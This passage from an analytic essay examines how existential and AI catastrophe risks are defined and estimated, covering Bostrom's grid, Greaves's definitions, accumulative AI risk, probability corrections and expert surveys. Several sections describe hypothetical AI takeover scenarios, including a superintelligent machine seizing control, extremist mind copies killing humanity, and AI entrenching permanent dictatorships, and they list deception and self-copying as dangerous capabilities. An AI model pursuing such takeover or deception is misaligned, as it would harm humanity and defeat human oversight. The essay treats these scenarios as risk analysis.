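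Bostrom's 2013 grid has the same difficulty. Ageing counts as crushing because it kills. If medicine defeats it after many generations, it is trans-generational and stays out of the X cell, but if nobody ever defeats it, it will affect all future generations and meet the rule for X, even though humanity could have a long and happy future with ordinary lifespans. The grid can avoid this by specifying whose fate the severity axis measures. For the X cell, that should be the fate of humankind as a whole, which ageing neither ends nor ruins.

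Genocide raises the same question about who the victim is. Bostrom classes it as local and terminal (or crushing, in the 2013 wording). Torres's extra axis adds something here, because the complete destruction of a people is local but lasts forever. Torres also narrows "terminal" to its dictionary meaning, so a group either still exists or does not. A genocide that killed nine-tenths of a people would then count as endurable for that people, like the bombing of Hiroshima in the table. Bostrom's wider definition handles this case better, because it also covers a group that survives with its prospects permanently crippled.

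### The words on the intensity axis

Torres also objects to the wider definition. Bostrom and Cirkovic call a harm terminal if it causes death or permanently and drastically reduces quality of life. People can survive the second kind of harm, so some "terminal" harms are endurable in the ordinary sense of the word. This is a fair complaint about the label, and Bostrom's change from "terminal" to "crushing" in 2013 resolves it.

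A related complaint is that the 2008 rule for existential risks mentions permanence twice, once in "terminal" and once in "trans-generational". This is less of a problem than it seems, because the two axes measure different things as long as intensity is about individuals. A harm is permanent for one person if it lasts for the rest of that person's life. A tyranny that lasted 80 years could be permanent in this sense for people who were born and died under it, even if later generations were free.

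The 2013 definitions still leave a gap. An endurable harm does not completely ruin quality of life, and a crushing one kills or does permanent damage. A year of torture followed by full recovery fits neither description.

Torres's last objection to this axis is that "imperceptible" does not belong beside "endurable", because a barely noticeable harm is just a very mild endurable one. Torres compares this to calling a kitchen a "small house". But in 2013 Bostrom defined endurable harms as causing "significant harm", which rules out imperceptible ones.

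The column for imperceptible harms is also useful. Torres's typology has no such column and counts every event of global scope as a global catastrophic risk. That would include global warming of 0.01 °C, one of Bostrom's examples of an imperceptible harm, so the objection fails.

### Good extinction and bad extinction

Redrawing the axes leaves open whose end the X cell refers to. Torres tests two answers, our species and intelligent life from Earth, and finds a counterexample to each.

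If natural selection turned *Homo sapiens* over millions of years into a new species that was wiser, healthier and more altruistic than we are, no humans would be left. Anyone who defines an existential risk as a threat to our species would have to call this a catastrophe, although it sounds like good news. Torres calls this the problem of good extinction.

Bostrom's definition avoids this objection because by "humanity" he means intelligent life that originated on Earth. He argues that the biological idea of a species does not match what we have reason to value. He suggests that permanently preventing humans from changing into something else might be an existential catastrophe.

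Torres asks whether chimpanzees would count as intelligent life if they survived a volcanic winter that killed us. On Bostrom's account they would not, because he takes "intelligent" to mean capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture. He accepts that another intelligent species might evolve in our place before the Earth becomes uninhabitable, but thinks this is far from certain.

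The case of bad extinction is more troubling for Bostrom. In this hypothetical case, someone copies the mind of a religious extremist into a computer, where it runs much faster than a brain. The mind makes many copies of itself, and together they build ever more intelligent versions. These keep the extremist's beliefs and kill all humans. They then spread through space, develop advanced technology and live happily. Intelligent life from Earth has survived and flourished, so by Bostrom's definition no existential catastrophe has occurred.

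One reply is that successors may lack the qualities we have reason to value, and Bostrom says there is no guarantee they would have them. This reply works for a machine that turns the solar system into a calculator, but not for Torres's example, in which the successors are happy and accomplished.

A better reply is that an event can be monstrous without being existential. The murder of eight billion people would still be global and crushing, and people can see that it is wrong without marking it with an X. But this reply creates a problem when people use the X cell to set priorities. Under maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, a 91% chance of the extremists' future would be better than a 90% chance of an equally happy human one.

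Torres proposes defining the group at risk as the current population or any future population "that we care about". This gives the expected answer in both cases, since we would presumably care about our wiser descendants and not about our murderers. But the definition gives no single answer when people care about different descendants. An engineer might be proud of happy machine descendants, for example, while a grandparent wants human ones.

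Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers a more impartial version: the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth. The definition includes "premature" because the universe will eventually become unable to support any life. "Sentient" means able to have experiences, so if unfeeling machines replaced us, that would count as extinction, though Greaves allows that it need not be a catastrophe if the machines went on to create large numbers of beings with good lives. The extremist's copies can presumably feel, so their takeover is not extinction under this definition either.

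The possibility of a good extinction, in which acceptable successors replace humans, is a decisive objection to protecting only our species. Bad extinction is still a real problem for Bostrom's alternative, and rewording it would not help, because people disagree about which successors would be acceptable. An assessor of AI takeover can at least report separately whether humans survive and whether whatever replaces them has a good future.

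### The values inside "potential"

Bostrom's definition also covers the loss of humanity's potential. Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue in *Democratising Risk* that the usual account of that potential relies on three contested beliefs. Transhumanism holds that exploring forms of life beyond the human has value. Total utilitarianism holds that we should maximize total well-being. Strong longtermism holds that, in some situations, we may be obliged to choose whatever has the best expected effects on the far future.

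Their best example is a world in which people live sustainably and fairly for a billion years but make no major technological progress. Bostrom would call this permanent stagnation, which puts it in the same cell, X, as a nuclear war that kills everyone. Many people would find that grouping absurd, and some would choose the billion years of fairness over a riskier high-tech future.

Bostrom replies that many moral outlooks favour preventing existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp answer that those outlooks give reasons to prevent extinction, but not to accept strong longtermism. They have a point, since a duty to hand on what our ancestors left us is a reason not to let humanity die out, but a peaceful low-tech society could fulfil that duty.

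Cremer and Kemp also argue that few people share the three beliefs. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of the 760 respondents were men, and the median age was in the early thirties. The second survey covered the association's members, so it doesn't measure how many other people would agree with the association. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that nobody knows how the wider public would answer, and that an unpopular view can be correct. They object to using one such view to decide which risks the whole world should worry about.

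The philosopher Toby Ord defines existential catastrophe more neutrally, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He proposes that humanity first make itself safe and then hold a "Long Reflection" on what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp object that this order is wrong, because we can't tell what threatens our potential until we know what it is.

This objection works only in part. An asteroid that killed everyone would rule out nearly every future that anyone wants, and we can know this without reflection. Cremer and Kemp accept that most people would want to avoid extinction. The order does matter for slowing down AI, which a transhumanist might see as a threat to our potential and someone else might see as a way to protect it.

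Cremer and Kemp recommend separating the science from the ethics. Researchers could study how likely extinction is, and what contributes to global catastrophes, without first agreeing on how bad extinction would be or which societies are worth having. This would also reduce confusion between existential risk and extinction risk. They report that the media have repeatedly presented Ord's estimate of existential risk as one of extinction risk.

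### Alternative definitions

Greaves surveys several ways to define an existential catastrophe. Each of them runs into a difficult case:

| An existential catastrophe is | Difficult case |
|---|---|
| The premature extinction of humanity, broadly understood | A permanent global tyranny does not count |
| An event that brings about the loss of most of the future's value | Helping someone across the road counts if, by an unforeseeable chain of events, it leads to a permanent tyranny |
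| An event that removes most of humanity's potential, meaning the value of the best future still possible | A tyranny with a 1% chance of being overthrown does not count |
| An event that brings about the loss of most of the future's expected value | A vast but brief episode of torture counts, even if everything then returns to normal |

The tyranny with a 1% chance of overthrow shows that "potential" can mean either the expected value of the future or the value of the best future still possible. Suppose a good future is worth 100, and both extinction and life under the tyranny are worth 0. If a good future had a 90% chance before the takeover, the expected value was 0.9 × 100 = 90. Afterwards it is 0.01 × 100 = 1, a loss of almost 99%. But the best possible future is still worth 100. Greaves concludes that "potential" should be understood as expected value.

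Greaves prefers the definition based on expected value, and adds that the loss must be permanent, to exclude the brief episode of torture. This improves on Bostrom's version because it doesn't mention technological maturity. Someone who thinks a fair, low-tech society would be an excellent future doesn't have to count a billion years of it as a catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp complain that abstract definitions like this one can hide people's values and do not specify how large a loss must be. Greaves accepts that the threshold is somewhat arbitrary and suggests that 50% or 90% would be reasonable. Hidden values are the more serious problem, and the remedy is for each assessor to state which futures they regard as good.

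Greaves's definition of existential catastrophe fails for people who expect the future to be worse than extinction. Greaves measures the value of humanity's future by comparing it with immediate, painless extinction. An event is existential if it lowers expected value by more than a large fraction of that amount. Someone who expects the future to contain more suffering than happiness might value it at −10 compared with extinction. If the large fraction is half, the threshold is −5. An event that makes no difference lowers expected value by 0, which is more than −5, so it would count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves recognises that the definition picks out very bad events only if premature extinction is very bad, and suggests that anyone who disagrees will need a different benchmark.

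### Extinction and extreme suffering in one cell

Pessimists have another reason to dislike the X cell, because it includes both an empty future and a future full of torment. Bostrom describes extinction and the other kinds of existential catastrophe as "of comparable seriousness". Torres at first wanted to reserve the term for extinction but later decided to include the worst disasters that people survive. Nobody could recover or learn from either kind, and Torres finds it hard to say which is less desirable.

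Those are good reasons to use one name for both, but not to treat them as equally bad. Suppose a good future is worth 100, extinction 0 and endless torment −1,000. At first there is a 90% chance of a good future and a 10% chance of extinction, which gives an expected value of 90. A proposed AI policy would cut the chance of extinction to 9% but create a 0.5% chance of endless torment. The chance of a good future would rise to 90.5%, so maxipok would favour the policy. But the expected value would fall to

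0.905 × 100 − 0.005 × 1,000 = 85.5.

The value of −1,000 is invented, and someone who thought torment no worse than extinction would support the policy. Putting both outcomes in the same cell hides this disagreement. Bostrom's 2013 grid already has a possible "hellish" column, though he leaves it unexplored. Anyone who uses the grid for AI should add it as a full column. This objection succeeds, and the problem it identifies is the easiest to fix.

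### Vulnerability and exposure

Even a grid with better cells would sort only outcomes, not how they come about. *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, by Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Cedervall Lauta and Matthijs Maas, criticises research on existential risk for focusing on disasters with a single origin and a direct path to harm. They want researchers to study vulnerability and exposure as well. Cremer and Kemp's first version of *Democratising Risk* (2021) explains vulnerability as how and why a hazard could harm humanity, and exposure as how and why humanity is in the hazard's way.

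In the power-grid example, a hospital without a backup generator is vulnerable, and a country that runs its water, phones and payments on one grid is highly exposed. Separating vulnerability from exposure helps identify more ways to reduce the harm. A generator protects patients whether the blackout comes from an AI-assisted attack or a storm, and the hospital can buy one without knowing which is more likely.

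Cremer and Kemp add a fourth component, the risk that comes from people's response to a danger. One of their examples is spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to offset global warming, which might look fairly safe by itself. But if a nuclear war stopped the spraying for a long time, the warming it had been masking would arrive within a few years.

In Bostrom's defence, a classification of outcomes does not have to include causes. Extinction belongs in the X cell whether it comes from one machine or many small failures. The objection applies when people place a whole hazard, such as "AI" or "climate change", in a single cell. Cremer and Kemp think it is naive to ask whether such a hazard is an existential risk. They would ask how much it raises the overall chance of extinction, given how vulnerable the world is, and by what routes.

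A second classification can cover the causes. *Classifying global catastrophic risks*, by Avin, Wintle and colleagues, sorts scenarios by the critical systems they damage, how the damage spreads around the world, and the failures of prevention and mitigation that allow it. Scenarios with very different origins can share a spread mechanism or a failure, so one precaution may work against several of them.

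### Slow accumulation

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two ways AI could lead to an existential catastrophe. A *decisive* risk is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent machine taking control. An *accumulative* risk builds up through smaller disruptions that weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which each emission of greenhouse gas seems minor.

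Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fabricated videos and personalised propaganda have made it hard to know what to believe. Governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out, and earlier disinformation makes it harder to restore order. Faults in AI systems spread to hospitals and communications, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

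Bostrom's grid can accommodate existential catastrophes that build up gradually, because they end in the same X cell as sudden ones. The "whimpers" he described in 2002 were already gradual declines. But assessors who rate job losses, propaganda and surveillance separately may put none of them in that cell, even if their combined effect belongs there.

An obvious objection to Kasirzadeh's story is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. Interconnection explains how a collapse could become global, but not why it would be permanent. Bostrom expects that people would eventually rebuild even after a complete collapse, and says a plausible story of permanent collapse must explain why they would not. One reason he suggests is that a resource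 needed for recovery might be gone for good. Kasirzadeh's story gives no such reason, so the global catastrophe it describes might or might not be existential.

### How local harms could become irreversible

A different ending could make the harm permanent. Suppose that after the blackouts many governments declare emergencies and use AI to monitor everyone's messages and movements, and that in a few countries the emergency government becomes a dictatorship. Cremer and Kemp warn that emergency powers can outlast the emergency, and cite the fall of the Weimar Republic to the Nazis as one decline that such powers helped cause.

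One such takeover is a local harm. It is also endurable, because dictatorships fall. Suppose they fall mainly with help from free countries, which shelter exiles, broadcast news and cut off trade. As an invented rule, let the chance that a dictatorship falls in any decade be

0.6 × the share of countries that are still free.

The table shows how long a dictatorship could expect to last if the share of free countries stayed the same for a century:

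| Countries still free | Chance of falling in a decade | Chance of lasting a century |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 54% | 0.04% |
| 50% | 30% | 3% |
| 10% | 6% | 54% |
| None | 0% | 100% |

Each takeover is the same kind of local event, but each makes all the existing dictatorships harder to remove. When the last free country falls, no outside help is left, so the harm becomes global and permanent and moves to the X cell. An assessor who rated every blackout and every takeover separately would find only local, endurable harms.

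The argument depends heavily on the zero in the bottom row. Dictatorships also collapse from within, when rulers die or soldiers refuse to fire. If each one had just a 1% chance per decade of ending this way, its chance of lasting 10,000 years would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. The first countries to be freed could then help to free the others. For the outcome to be existential, AI would also have to prevent collapse from within, perhaps by replacing the soldiers and settling who rules next. Anyone who claims that small AI harms could add up to an existential catastrophe needs to identify a mechanism like this, as well as a way for the harms to spread.

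Avin and colleagues' three dimensions help find the weak points in this chain. The critical systems are electricity and constitutional government. Dictatorship spreads because each takeover removes help that other countries relied on, and the main failure of prevention is an emergency law with no end date. A legislature can add an end date without settling whether AI belongs in the X cell.

Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms well enough to predict a collapse. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity makes the account more realistic, and calls for computer simulations and a network of bodies to watch for warning signs, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. But a realistic account can still be useless for prediction, and Kasirzadeh does not say where the critical thresholds lie. The invented example at least suggests that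 monitors should track how long each dictatorship lasts as well as how many new ones appear, because a count of new ones would miss the danger if old ones were falling just as fast.

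## Estimating likelihood when there is no track record

To put a hazard in a likelihood band, an assessor normally needs comparable past cases to count, a system that behaves much the same from year to year, and a stated period. Asteroid impacts can meet these conditions. In 2002 Bostrom cited an estimate that a body at least 1 km across hits the Earth about once every 500,000 years. The solar system changes slowly, so the same rate should hold for the next century, which gives a chance of about 100 in 500,000, or 1 in 5,000, of a hit.

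Experts still have to specify which asteroids they mean. Bostrom thinks killing all of humanity would probably take one 3 to 10 km across, which is rarer than a smaller one. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) cites an expert estimate of about one in a billion per year for large impacts, or 1 in 10 million per century. The two figures are 2,000 times apart because they cover asteroids of different sizes, and astronomers can check both by counting craters and surveying the sky.

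Nobody can do the same for an AI catastrophe, because no AI system has killed a million people. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, describe two ways to estimate likelihood without a track record. One is to assume that large disasters follow the same statistical pattern as small ones, as researchers have done with deaths from bioterrorism. That assumption is hard to justify for AI, because a chatbot's everyday mistakes may have little in common with a superintelligent machine taking control.

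The other way is to split the disaster into steps that have happened before and multiply their probabilities. Beard and colleagues mention two published estimates of the chance that risky influenza research would start a pandemic. Both used the same simple model, a laboratory infection followed by a failure of containment, but their results differed by a factor of more than ten million. In a matrix where each row covers a tenfold range of likelihood, the two estimates would be at least seven rows apart.

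A short record without disasters doesn't help much either. Beard and colleagues give the example of an asteroid strike with a 0.4% chance each year. The chance of seeing none in a century is 0.996¹⁰⁰, or 67%. People have used AI chatbots widely for only about four years. Even if the chance of a catastrophe had been 5% each year, the chance of four years without one would have been 81%. The record is even less informative about extinction, since nobody would survive to record it.

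AI systems are also less stable than the things engineers usually assess. To estimate how likely a power grid is to fail, engineers combine the known failure rates of its generators, transformers and breakers. Wisakanto and colleagues explain that nobody can divide a modern AI model into parts this way, and that its behaviour can change with retraining or a new release. They compare the task to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running.

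Converting a forecast about AI from one period to another is guesswork, because the risk may not be steady. Asteroids strike at a steady rate, so a chance of 1 in 5,000 per century means 1 in 100,000 per five years. Suppose someone gives AI a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100. If the danger were steady, the chance in the next five years would be about 0.7%. If only machines built after 2050 were dangerous, it would be close to zero, and if the danger were concentrated in the next few years, it could be nearly 10%.

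### Frequency and degree of belief

Frequentists define probability as how often something happens over many trials, so an unprecedented event hardly has a probability. Bayesians define it as a degree of belief, which a person should revise as evidence comes in. Beard and colleagues found that 45% of the sources they reviewed, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on subjective opinion.

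Bostrom argues that the relevant probability for existential risk is a degree of belief, roughly the confidence that an ideally reasonable observer would have in the disaster given the evidence available now. In his example, someone stands outside a cave and cannot tell whether a hungry lion is inside. Even if the cave is empty, it is unsafe for that person, who should stay out if the expected harm of going in exceeds the expected benefit. Someone who shone a torch inside and saw no lion could reasonably lower the probability, though nothing in the cave would have changed.

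The case for this approach is that decision-makers often have to use imprecise and disputed expert judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice. A government that waits to learn how often AI causes harm before regulating it leaves it unregulated in the meantime. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching it. Those engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on either.

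No ideally reasonable observer is available, and real people disagree. In 2002 Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25%. In 2013 he described estimates of 10% to 20% for this century as fairly typical among people who had studied the question. He also cited an informal poll, mostly of academics, with a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by 2100. The British government's Stern Review on climate change assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction per year, or 9.5% per century, but it used this figure to decide how much weight to give the future.

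More evidence would normally bring such estimates together, but here there is too little of it. Suppose one person thinks the probability of an AI catastrophe is 10% and another thinks it is 0.1%. Both then see a warning sign that is three times as likely to appear if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not. Under Bayes' rule, each should multiply their odds by three. The first person's odds rise from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of 25%, while the second person's probability rises to about 0.3%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, but the first estimate is still more than 80 times the second.

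A subjective probability is only as good as the reasons behind it. Beard and colleagues report that a few hours of training can teach most people to judge how uncertain they are, but that few people who publish estimates of existential risk mention having had this training. They also point out that nobody can test experts on their record of predicting extinctions. One could test them on smaller questions about AI, but success on those may not carry over to predicting extinction.

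### When the analysis itself may be wrong

A very low probability has a further problem, even if it comes from a careful calculation. Ord and colleagues point out that a calculation gives the chance of a disaster only on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

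Suppose an AI developer's analysis gives a 5 in 100 million chance that a model will cause a catastrophe. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysis has a serious flaw and, if it does, a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The total is

(5 × 10⁻⁸ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.05 × 10⁻⁶,

or about 1 in a million. This is 21 times the developer's figure, and about 95% of it comes from the possibility that the analysis is wrong.

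In Wisakanto and colleagues' tenfold likelihood table, the hazard moves up two rows, from LL-1 to LL-3. If the catastrophe were human extinction, its rating would rise from 6 to 7. Ord and colleagues' example starts from one in a billion and also ends at just over one in a million. It changes the rating more, because an assessor who rounded one in a billion down to LL-0 would rate extinction 0 instead of 7.

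Making the original figure smaller would not help. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk about particle experiments. If an argument for such a number had the same 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and disaster had the same 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if it was, the total risk would still be one in a million.

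To judge whether a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is reasonable, Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Some retractions are for misconduct, but many flawed papers are never retracted, so serious flaws are probably more common than that estimate.

Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws into three kinds:

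- The *theory* may be wrong. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because physicists did not yet know that radioactive decay heats it.
- The *model* may leave something out. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had neglected the contribution of one form of lithium.
- The *calculation* may contain a slip. Studies of hospitals suggest that 1% to 2% of drug doses are wrong, although staff know that lives depend on them.

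A long argument has many steps that could be wrong. Before physicists started the RHIC particle collider, some of them examined whether it could turn the whole planet into "strange matter". They put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk they calculated.

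The safety argument for RHIC did have a flaw. It relied partly on the Earth's long survival, but people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Max Tegmark and Bostrom noticed this after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected analysis put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so the flaw had not been hiding a large danger. One case is not enough to estimate how often flaws are harmless, which is the number in the formula that people know least about.

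Ord and colleagues argue that the possibility of an unknown error should raise a very low probability estimate. They accept that such errors can generally lower a probability as easily as raise it, but an estimate of 5 in 100 million can rise much further than it can fall. Similarly, possible errors should lower an estimate near 100%. For estimates in between, such as 10%, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw makes almost no difference.

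Another objection is that every argument might be flawed, so this reasoning would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil. But there is no plausible way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, and holding on to it seems just as likely to cause that outcome, so the two risks cancel out. AI developers cannot use this reply, since people have described specific ways AI could cause a catastrophe.

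But they can look for a second safety argument that does not depend on the first. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. With the numbers above, the total risk falls back to about 5 in 100 million and the hazard returns to LL-1. For AI, one argument might be that the model lacks a dangerous ability, and another that it has no access to the equipment it would need. But if a single team made both arguments using the same tests, one mistake could invalidate both.

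### The 2026 Delphi study

Most estimates of AI catastrophe are far too high for this correction to matter, and they are based on opinion. The largest recent set is in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026). They used the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own.

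The study involved 272 experts from 37 countries. To qualify, they needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI governance and risk. They answered in September 2025 and could revise their answers in October and November. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

The experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk, from discrimination to loss of control, but estimated severity only for those on which they claimed expertise. The number of experts per risk therefore ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI systems that nobody can interpret.

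For each risk, experts distributed 100 points across five levels of severity, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. For example, 15 points on the top level meant a 15% chance of catastrophe. The experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and companies continue their existing practices but add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

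The severity scale covered ten areas of harm, including these three:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | No injuries or minor ones | Under $10,000 | No violations or minor ones |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
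| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global collapse of democracy, or permanent authoritarian rule |

If a risk could cause several types of harm, experts had to use the highest level that applied, according to MIT FutureTech, the research group that led the study. A financial loss of $100 billion was therefore enough to count as a catastrophe, even if nobody died.

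Under business as usual, the average estimate for a catastrophe by 2030 was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The experts gave these estimates for the five risks with the highest average severity:

| Risk | Business as usual (95% interval) | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9% to 26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1% to 27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1% to 24.8%) | 11% |
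| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0% to 21.6%) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9% to 18.1%) | 5% to 10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" means abilities such as deception, weapons design and self-copying, whether the harm comes from misuse, an accident or the AI system's own goals. "Competitive dynamics" means developers or states racing each other and releasing unsafe systems.

Mitigations lowered the expected severity of every risk, but five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. None of the 24 risks fell below 5%.

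### What the percentages mean

Saeri and colleagues state that these figures summarise expert beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. Many of the risks have no historical rate to start from. The experts specialise in AI risk, not forecasting, and some volunteered for the study, so they may worry more than other experts. Saeri and colleagues add that domain experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than proven forecasters do.

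The 95% interval shows how precisely the study measured the experts' average opinion, and the true probability of a catastrophe could lie far outside it. It also doesn't directly show how much the experts disagreed. About 120 of them rated dangerous capabilities, and with that many answers, an interval this wide implies a standard deviation of more than 25 percentage points. Since nobody can answer below zero, some experts must have put the chance of catastrophe at 50% or more, while many others were well below the average.

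The format may also have raised the figures. Someone with no idea how to answer might spread the 100 points evenly, giving each level 20%, which is close to the highest estimates in the study. The experts as a group were not simply doing this, because an even spread would give an average severity of 3 out of 5, and dangerous capabilities averaged 3.49. Still, the estimates might have been lower if the form had offered only "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", or if experts had answered in odds such as 1 in 1,000.

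Saeri and colleagues acknowledge problems with their severity scale. It has no level for a loss of $50 billion, because they raised the threshold for catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion after a trial and left the level below unchanged. They also suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. The scale's exchange rate between lives and money is also odd. A million deaths and $100 billion mark the start of the same level, which makes one death equivalent to $100,000, whereas in Wisakanto and colleagues' matrix it is usually equivalent to $10 million.

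A catastrophe on this scale can be the sum of many smaller harms. One expert wrote that it would be hard to keep the cost of AI discrimination under $20 billion a year with practical measures. That comes to $100 billion over five years, so many unfair decisions about loans and jobs could together count as a catastrophe if experts added up the losses.

It would also be wrong to combine the 18 risks as if they were independent. If they were, and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for this probability, and they think the outcomes are probably correlated. The categories overlap, so one AI-assisted biological attack could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

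### Putting the results in a matrix

All 24 risks land in the top two rows of a table with tenfold bands:

| Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Risks under business as usual | Risks with mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 100% | 18 | 5 |
| 1% to 10% | 6 | 19 |
| Below 1% | 0 | 0 |

All the figures are for the catastrophic level, so the risks also share one severity column. A matrix could have dozens of cells and still give these 24 risks only two ratings. This is range compression again, and it would hide much of what the study measured. With mitigations, the estimate for dangerous capabilities falls by almost half, from 21.5% to 12%, but the risk stays in the top row. The estimate for competitive dynamics falls by a similar number of percentage points, from 16.6% to 7%, and that risk moves down a row. Someone who saw only the matrix would think the mitigations had reduced only the risk from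 competitive dynamics.

The severity column is a bigger problem than the rows. It runs from a million deaths to human extinction, so its worst outcome is about 8,000 times as deadly as its mildest lethal one. Bostrom's grid would separate the two, since humanity could recover from a million deaths. The study cannot show how much of the experts' 21.5% probability applies to each outcome. Almost all of it could be the chance of a disaster that humanity would survive, or it could include a substantial chance of extinction.

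In Wisakanto and colleagues' matrix, a loss of $100 billion would be HSL-3 if the threshold for HSL-4 is corrected to $400 billion. A million deaths would be HSL-4, and extinction would be HSL-6. In the top row, these three levels have ratings of 7, 8 and 9, so a single answer from the Delphi study could justify any of the three ratings.

### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower estimates for an AI catastrophe by 2030, ranging from 0.01% to 0.35% according to Saeri and colleagues. The Delphi estimate for dangerous capabilities is between 60 and about 2,000 times as high.

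Different definitions could explain much of this gap. The tournaments required 800 million deaths, not one million, and did not count financial losses. Suppose, for example, that each doubling of the death toll halves the chance of reaching it. A disaster 800 times as deadly would then be 1/800 as likely, and 21.5% would become 0.027%, well inside the tournament range. If the chance halved only with each fourfold increase in deaths, 21.5% would become about 0.8%, a little above that range.

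Perhaps neither rule fits AI. A superintelligent machine that was able and willing to kill a million people might well go on to kill everyone, so raising the threshold would barely lower the probability. Someone who expects this kind of disaster cannot explain the gap by definitions alone.

Estimates are also harder to compare when studies summarize expert opinion differently. The Delphi study reports means, while the best-known tournament reports medians for its main results. If seven experts say 1% and three say 70%, the mean is 21.7% and the median is 1%.

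The estimates look more alike when multiplied by the death toll. A 21.5% chance of a million deaths is 215,000 expected deaths. For a disaster that kills 800 million, the tournament range gives 80,000 to 2.8 million expected deaths. This comparison is rough, because the thresholds are only minimums and an event can count as a catastrophe in the Delphi study without killing anyone. But it shows that the group with the lower percentage is not necessarily less worried.

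To find a difference of belief, one has to compare people who answered the same question. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did this in 2022 with 169 people. Of these, 80 were "superforecasters", who had a record of accurate short-term predictions, and 89 were experts. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives their median forecasts for 2100, covering all causes and not only AI:

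| | Catastrophe by 2100 | Human extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 20% | 6% |
| Superforecasters | 9% | 1% |

Both groups used the same definitions, so they really did disagree, by a factor of about two on catastrophe and six on extinction. The organisers had hoped that discussion and cash prizes would lead the groups to agree, but Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that their estimates did not converge.

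The superforecasters' record might seem a good reason to prefer their lower numbers. But the organisers later checked 38 short-term questions from the tournament, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had done about equally well overall. On AI, the superforecasters did worse. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the probabilities that each group gave to the scores AI models went on to achieve:

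| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. This weakens any forecast of low risk that depended on slow progress, especially for 2030. It doesn't prove that the groups also underestimated the danger, since a capable model can be safe. A reader who uses the tournament's figures today should probably raise them, although the test results cannot show by how much.

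### Whether a coarse band is honest

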